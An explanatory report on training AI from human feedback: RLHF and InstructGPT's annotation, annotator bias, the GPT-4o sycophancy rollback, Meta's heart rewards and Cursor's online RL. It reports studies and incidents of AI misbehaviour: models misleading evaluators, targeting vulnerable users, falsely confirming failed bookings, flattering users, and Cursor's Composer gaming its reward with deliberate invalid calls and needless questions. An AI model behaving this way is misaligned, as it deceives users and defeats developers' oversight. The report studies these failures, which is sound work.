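Waymo's own figures make it very unlikely that people secretly control its cars, as a person controlled the chess machine that Mechanical Turk is named after. The cars drive more than four million miles a week, which would take more than 200,000 hours at 20 miles an hour. Seventy remote agents on duty day and night work fewer than 12,000 hours a week. Claims that the cars aren't autonomous at all spread online while the company kept quiet about its remote staff, according to Futurism.

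Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and all of them refused to say. The office argues that if the vehicles need help often, they still rely heavily on people and the companies' claims of autonomy are exaggerated.

Koopman's objection concerns the industry's scale of automation. At level 2, a person supervises the system and is responsible for the driving. At level 4, the system drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and must reach a safe stop without help. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, before returning to level 4. He argues that supplying even one additional input can make someone a driver, even if they have no accelerator.

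In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo replied that its agents neither drive nor monitor the cars, and that the software decides whether to use their advice. An outside auditor confirmed in 2025 that this work counted as remote assistance, not remote driving, though the auditor used an industry consortium's definition. The newsletter Changing Lanes sides with Waymo and compares Waymo's agents to air traffic controllers. It says that staff at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide, by contrast, can operate cars remotely.

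Waymo has the stronger argument about who drives. An agent who answers a question about cones isn't watching the road or ready to brake, so calling them a level 2 driver stretches the term. But the power cut showed that the service as a whole still depended on people. When answers came late, some cars stood in the middle of junctions, although a level 4 system should be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Smith asked whether a car that simply pauses until help arrives meets that standard, and one that pauses in a busy junction does not seem to.

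Lawmakers have begun to propose rules for remote assistance. Markey's office announced a bill that would set standards for agents' location, qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report on remote assistance. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal that would let Washington, DC's regulator set a ratio of remote operators to cars. A minimum ratio would prevent the worst understaffing, but one based on ordinary demand would still provide too few operators when a third of a city loses power.

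## InstructGPT: training a model on people's rankings of its answers

The prompt "Write a story about a wise frog" has no right answer, unlike most of the questions that Waymo's cars send to remote agents, such as which lane the cones close. Few people could write a really good frog story for a model to imitate, but almost anyone can read two and say which is better.

Annotators could also score each story, but people use scales differently and their standards drift as they work. Two annotators can rank stories in the same order even if one always scores them a point lower than the other. In 2022 OpenAI used rankings like these to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions and the basis for ChatGPT. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

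### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with people's judgements.

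Their software showed a person two clips of a simulated robot, each lasting one or two seconds. The person chose one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the software discarded the pair. A model called a reward model learned from these choices to predict people's judgements. The robot then practised to get a higher score from the reward model, and the software sent the person new clips of its attempts. After less than an hour and 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves, a robot called Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

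They also tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons by people, mostly contractors, gave results close to training on the real reward. Contractors usually took three to five seconds per comparison. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons by people, the program still couldn't finish the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

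Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also ran a test in which software supplied perfect comparisons and scores. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that a model had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

When people made comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had no examples of such play to learn from, so people have to keep judging new behaviour as the program changes.

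### Turning choices into scores

A comparison says only which of two things won, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A has the score r(A) and B has the score r(B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

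The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. If the difference is 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, or about 73%.

| A's score minus B's | Chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model learns the same way as the dog classifier at the start of this report. Suppose it scores A one point above B, which implies a probability of 0.731 that the annotator prefers A. The penalty is −ln 0.731 = 0.31 if the annotator did prefer A, and −ln 0.269 = 1.31 if they preferred B, in which case training moves the two scores closer together. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over a whole clip and assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time.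 Without that assumption, one mistaken answer on an obvious pair would produce a very large penalty.

The formula assumes that all answers can be scored on one scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent the preferences of people who mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

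### Forty contractors and a ranking screen

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied this to GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Candidates first took a screening test, in which they

- flagged sensitive passages, such as toxic or violent ones, which the researchers had also flagged;
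- ranked several answers to the same request, which the researchers had also ranked;
- wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers marked out of 7;
- said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI included the last question because it could not legally choose contractors by their background, but wanted a team that could recognise what would offend many different groups.

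The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text that a user gives a model), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the trained model's answers to another 33,000 prompts, about 80% of which came from OpenAI's customers.

The labelling software first showed one answer at a time. The contractor rated each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. A second screen showed all the answers to the same prompt, and the contractor ranked them from best to worst. The software encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

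Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Ranking nine answers is much quicker than judging 36 pairs separately, but the 36 comparisons aren't independent. A contractor who misreads one of the nine answers may get all eight of its comparisons wrong.

The overlap also meant that when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on each answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data and began to memorise the examples. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their penalties. Each answer then had to go through the model only once per pass, which also saved computing time.

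The reward model learned only from the order of the answers. A contractor might have rated three answers 7, 6 and 1, but the ranking doesn't show that the gap between the last two is larger than the gap between the first two.

### Training on the reward model's scores

In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 more customer prompts and the reward model scored them, without further human labels. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

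A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. With enough training, a language model may find strange answers that score highly though no person would like them. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had imitated the contractors:

reward = r(prompt, answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability).

If an answer becomes ten times as likely as before, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it started, even when moving further would raise its score. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests.

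### What the rankings achieved

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (± 3 points). When GPT-3 was also given a carefully written prompt with examples, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers should use only the information supplied, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

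InstructGPT was trained to give answers that its contractors preferred, so their ratings might overstate how much other people would like it. OpenAI therefore also collected ratings from annotators who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. These annotators preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on 40 particular people, but weaker evidence about what the public would prefer, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

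Pairs of contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, and pairs of unscreened annotators agreed 77.3% of the time. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement, so, ignoring ties, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. To test how well reward models could predict these choices, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups 72.4% of the time, about as often as two contractors agreed with each other, and the choices of contractors in the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

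The contractors may have agreed only 73% of the time because they made random mistakes or because they wanted different things from an answer. If they all shared one view, each would have had to make a mistake about 16% of the time to produce this rate, and a majority vote would recover most of their intended choices. If they wanted different things, a vote would only show what the larger group preferred. OpenAI couldn't tell these cases apart for most of its data because, to save money, it had usually asked only one contractor to rank each set of answers.

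The written instructions also shaped the model. Contractors were told to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. The researchers also changed the priorities during the project, so contractors put helpfulness first when ranking the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

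### Sliders, pairs and lists

OpenAI did not test whether another screen would have produced a different model. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of screen in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022 and published in 2026. Participants used one of six interfaces to judge a program's results:

1. one result, with a slider for its quality;
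2. two results, with a choice between them or a tie;
3. several results, each with its own slider;
4. several results to rank, without ties;
5. several results to rank, with ties allowed;
6. several results to place on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", so that participants could show ties and also how far apart the results were.

All six also had an "I don't know" option. Half of the 360 participants worked on summaries of news articles and half on the colours of photographs. After each round of judgements, software adjusted a few settings, such as the length of the summary or the brightness of the photograph, and produced new results. Participants could stop after the first few rounds if they were satisfied, and had to stop after 20.

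The single slider did worst. People needed more rounds and more time per result with it than with pairs or several sliders. The number of rounds did not differ consistently among the other five interfaces.

A list took longer per round than a pair, but Ou and colleagues found no clear difference in the time per result. This supports OpenAI's choice to use rankings. If the time per answer stays the same, ranking four answers takes twice as long as comparing two but gives six comparisons instead of one, or three times as many per minute, although the comparisons overlap. The finding may not hold for nine long answers, which are much harder to keep in mind than a few photographs.

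The forced ranking had a drawback. When comparing summaries, people who couldn't declare a tie chose "I don't know" more often than those who could. Some probably found two summaries equally good and had no other way to say so, which means a developer would be wrong to read all these answers as a lack of opinion.

Ou and colleagues recommend the sixth interface, or pairs when speed matters most. They report that people liked the results from the sixth interface better than those from all the others, but their statistics clearly support this only for photographs. For summaries, participants rated the sixth interface's results clearly higher than those from the single slider, but not clearly higher than those from several sliders. The other comparisons rely on a score that the software inferred from people's choices, and for summaries, pairs did better than the sixth interface in the printed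 figures.

The satisfaction results are even less clear. Participants were fairly satisfied with all six interfaces, with average ratings above 50 out of 100. But for the interface for ranking summaries with ties, one passage gives an average of 74, while the table of statistics implies 59. The study therefore doesn't show whether people prefer lists to pairs.

The study has other limits that matter for RLHF. Its interfaces used different optimisation software, which may explain some of the differences in their results. The software for pairs and rankings ignored ties and "I don't know" answers. The study also tuned results for one person at a time and trained no reward model, so it doesn't show which interface would produce the best chatbot.

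In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that AI researchers treat the annotation interface as a technical detail although it affects the quality of the data, and compares six designs. One of them arranges a simulated robot's behaviours on a circular chart, with similar ones close together. Annotators choose two groups and compare them, and the software turns each group comparison into many comparisons between individual behaviours. This saves time if every behaviour in one group is better than every behaviour in the other, but if the groups overlap in quality, some of the individual comparisons will be wrong.

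*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a system with a labelling process similar to OpenAI's two screens. Annotators first score each answer on its own for factual support, safety and format, and then compare the answers side by side. The individual scores help because an unsafe answer can win a comparison against a worse one but will still fail the safety check.

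### Long answers, confident answers and hasty opinions

People often have to judge an answer they can't fully check, so they rely on how it looks. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer answers therefore often look more helpful, and annotators often prefer fluent answers that are wrong. A reward model learns these biases. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to add about 0.4 points for length, and the language model can gain those points by padding every answer.

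Developers can compare answers of similar length or have experts check the facts, but both remedies require someone to have noticed the bias. A preference for lists or a cheerful tone could affect the data in the same way without anyone looking for it.

Some answers may not reflect a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording. In two RLHF datasets, they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a scale of 100. They found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, whereas pure noise should have pulled ratings towards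 the middle. Removing these annotators isn't obviously right, though, since someone may be inconsistent because the question is hard.

The usual checks on annotators are also less useful for rankings. A control item needs a known correct answer, and the question of which of two good frog stories is better doesn't have one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that such checks, along with measures of agreement, work poorly when applied to preferences instead of ordinary labels. A developer can include pairs in which one answer is plainly bad, but these identify only annotators who aren't reading.

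### Disagreement and whose preferences count

OpenAI published its agreement rate, but most major articles on RLHF leave such figures out of their methods, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). That study measured agreement among three psychiatrists, who used the same instructions and scoring guide to rate 360 answers by language models to invented messages about mental health.

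The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. This measure is close to 1 when raters give each answer nearly the same score and close to 0 when the scores depend mostly on who gave them. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage, and least about attention disorders. Their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

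In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their ratings. One put safety first, another tried to keep the person talking, and the third gave more weight to the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise view that none of the experts holds. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but enough to show that hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement.

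RLHF can also magnify a majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores short answers ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points higher. Under the penalty described above, the optimal language model multiplies the starting odds of a short answer by exp(0.405/β). If short and long answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1, so the model gives a short answer 98% of the time.

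The choice of annotators therefore matters. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Almost all the text the contractors judged was in English. They saw each prompt but not what it was for, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

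Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model reflected the preferences of their contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of customers admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. They did not claim that these were the right people to ask. Outsiders now know less about how the big companies do this work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that companies publish descriptions of how their models should behave but not how they turn these into instructions for annotators. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a model does what its annotators were supposed to reward.

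### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Annotators' bias towards long or confident answers is a fixed weakness. Training may also make a model better at exploiting such weaknesses, which would be more serious. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers.

In one task, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

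The researchers trained the story model in two ways. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Programs earned a reward for passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked them. RLHF raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. The evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones:

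| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were still careful after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the stories, as before, and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the outputs had changed. The story model invented more believable quotations and statistics, and it no longer began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which faulty programs now often passed. One such program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the full set.

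These results became a standard example of a danger in RLHF, but part of the training was faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut each story to 482 tokens, while the average story had about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. When they repeated the training, the model chose the same option, either the first or the second, about 98% of the time.

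Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced the language model with a newer one and had it reason before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the gain came from having the full text. They ran these tests only with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena and did not repeat them with human evaluators. They found a milder version of the flaw in the programming task, where about a third of the problems were cut short.

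The original researchers reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*. They argue that many companies also cut long texts, and that withholding the story imitated people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is partly convincing, since annotators often judge answers without having read the sources. But the original article mentioned neither decision and presented the training as ordinary practice.

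The measurements on people still stand, because evaluators did accept more wrong answers. They show that when training doesn't reward correct answers, a model can learn to give wrong answers that sound right. The corrected experiment suggests that training encourages this much less when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. So the risk is greatest on tasks that are too hard for annotators to check, and these become more common as models improve.

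### Helping annotators to judge

One response is to have another model write a critique pointing out possible errors before the annotator decides. A person who can't search a long story in three minutes may still be able to check one doubtful quotation. Wen and colleagues supported this idea in 2024 but noted that researchers had seldom tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors. The critiquing model can also make mistakes, or miss the same errors as the model it criticises, particularly if both learned from the same annotators.

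*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and Weinkauf, 2025) presents an interface for comparing two answers. It uses a language model to split each answer into separate factual claims, then draws lines between similar claims and fades the less relevant ones. Annotators still choose one answer, but they no longer have to search two blocks of text for the differences. In a study with 160 participants, the interface raised accuracy by 5% on average and added 18 seconds to each judgement. It helped most when people were unsure.

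Whether that is worth the time depends on how else the developer could spend the money. A second annotator would reduce random slips but not mistakes that most people make when they skim. Splitting the answer into claims can help with those too, unless the model leaves out the claim that matters.

Annotators can also give feedback on specific parts of an answer. In the interface described in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they highlight passages they like in green and those they dislike in red, give reasons, and then choose between the answers. An ordinary comparison rewards the whole of the preferred answer, even if it contains an invented fact, whereas a red highlight shows which sentence to change. Other developers have experts write down in advance what a good answer must contain.

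More varied annotators would give a fairer picture of what people want, but Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger pool cannot settle disagreements like those among their psychiatrists, because the extra ratings would still go into a single average. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group, and training models that can follow the preferences of different groups. With separate scores for each group, a chatbot could give short answers to people who like them and long answers to people who prefer those, but someone would still have to decide which psychiatrist's approach to use for a person in danger.

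## ChatGPT and Cursor: training on users' reactions to a product

OpenAI paid contractors to rank InstructGPT's answers and told them what to look for. Users of a finished product also react to its output, for free and in far greater numbers, but they have no instructions and are busy with something else. ChatGPT collects explicit feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. Cursor, a code editor, suggests code and records whether the programmer accepts it. This feedback is implicit, because the programmer presses Tab to get the code, not to rate it. The makers of both products have trained models on these reactions.

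### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". OpenAI published a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together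 they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer leads by

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

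The candid answer still leads by 0.02 when thumbs ratings carry 30% of the weight, but at 40% the flattering answer leads by 0.04 and training starts to favour it. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal or say how the model behaved without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change they caused.

OpenAI had tested the update in three ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave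 more weight to the users' reactions than to the experts' concerns and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the company was partly testing the model on the same kind of approval it had trained it to get.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and change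 how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

### Why approval in the moment rewards flattery

People usually rate an answer just after reading it, before they know the results of following it. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message to their brother may enjoy hearing that they are right and brave to speak up. Few people go back to change their rating after the quarrel that follows. Users, like paid annotators, may also miss mistakes in an answer that sounds good.

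In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The software flagged those in which Claude might be distorting the user's view of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions, for example by scripting their messages to a partner. All three kinds of conversation received an above-average share of thumbs-up.

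Ratings differed when a conversation contained signs of actual harm. Among people who had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements in a way that went against their own values, the share of thumbs-up was well below average, often because they had come to regret it. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The data come only from people who chose to rate, and cannot show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

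The researchers also tested whether a reward model would pass on this preference. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour, then had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best answer to each prompt. The selected answers included about the same share of problematic ones as the full set, so the reward model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected for it.

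### Learning which users to manipulate

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on user approval could lead a model to do, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Their training method needs only single answers marked good or bad, which thumbs ratings provide, whereas InstructGPT's reward model needed comparisons between answers.

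The model soon learned to do whatever earned approval in each setting:

- When users in a therapy-style chat wanted to return to drugs or violence, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it said that the booking had gone through.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

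At first all the simulated users rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice.

A model scores higher if it targets harmful answers at the users who reward them. Suppose 2% of users give +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a sound one, and the other 98% do the opposite. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. One that can tell the two groups apart, and gives each the answers it prefers, averages 1. A developer who looks only at average satisfaction would hardly notice the difference, but training still pushes the model towards the higher score.

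Two remedies only partly worked. Adding standard safety data improved the therapy model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on its behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Scores on general tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original.

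Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions so that harmful answers would win approval. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find such users if they exist, but not how many there are. The researchers argued that a small minority was enough, which is plausible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But neither the GPT-4o update nor the Claude ratings show a model singling out vulnerable people. Sharma and McCain's team found that worrying conversations were more common among vulnerable users, but these users may have asked for this kind of help more often.

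### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has tested the idea on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would get a heart, which users add by holding a finger on the message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, and this link was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-up.

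They then trained three versions of the chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, with the hearts given a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

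The 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot also became more cheerful, less helpful and more likely to try to end conversations. People often leave a heart when they are saying goodbye, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model learned this connection, and the chatbot began to say goodbye when the conversation wasn't ending. For example, it answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

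The reward model did its task well, with scores that correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues suggest using it to screen new versions, alongside other checks. They warn that slower signals, such as whether people come back, are much harder to predict from a single reply. This also makes it harder for OpenAI to keep its promise to favour long-term satisfaction.

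### Cursor: when a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next code change and suggests it. It runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day across all users. Wrong suggestions interrupt programmers, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described a simple reward for this. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

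0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 40% | +0.15 |
| 80% | +0.55 |

The model's expected reward for making a suggestion is therefore positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer can set a different threshold t by making the reward 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. GitHub's rival, Copilot, had used a separate small model to score each suggestion and hide those scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back poor suggestions.

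Cursor trains the model with a form of reinforcement learning. The calculation is valid only for actions by the current version of the model, so Cursor can't use reactions to earlier versions. After each update, it releases the new version to users and collects their reactions for the next update, which follows 1.5 to 2 hours later.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions.

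Like the ESP Game, the simple scheme favors safe answers over more useful ones. A closing bracket gets the same 0.75 reward as ten useful lines and is much easier to get right, just as "dog" was a safer guess than the breed. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

### Composer's ways round the reward

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks in a programmer's files. Developers mostly train such models in simulated settings. Cursor's Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that a setting is fake and try tricks there. Training on live use avoids this problem and the difficulty of simulating the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026)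 reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. It reads files and runs commands by sending requests known as tool calls. Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to send one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

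Both tricks worked because scoring zero was better than a likely penalty. Tab is meant to avoid likely penalties in this way because nobody asked for its suggestions, but a user who gives Composer a task wants it to make an attempt.

Cursor's researchers argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object. The argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. Code that doesn't run will soon annoy the programmer, but many users liked the April version of GPT-4o. Even for code, it was Cursor's own monitoring that caught the needless questions.

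### What a thumb, an acceptance and a later edit tell the developer

| Reaction | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | The person liked or disliked the answer | Whether the answer was true, and what everyone else thought |
| Acceptance | The suggestion looked worth having | Whether it worked, and how much the person rewrote |
| Later edit, or none | The code was or wasn't good enough to keep | Whether a change corrected a mistake or followed a new plan, and whether anyone checked the code they kept |

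Users rarely give a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found that they rated only about 0.6% of conversation turns over nine weeks.

Having few ratings would be less of a problem if they came from typical users. Suppose 9,000 people are satisfied and 1,000 are not, and that 0.5% of the satisfied press thumbs-up while 5% of the dissatisfied press thumbs-down. The developer receives 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down for a product that 90% of people like. Comparing the ratings of two versions of the product is safer, provided that people with the same opinion are equally likely to press the buttons in both.

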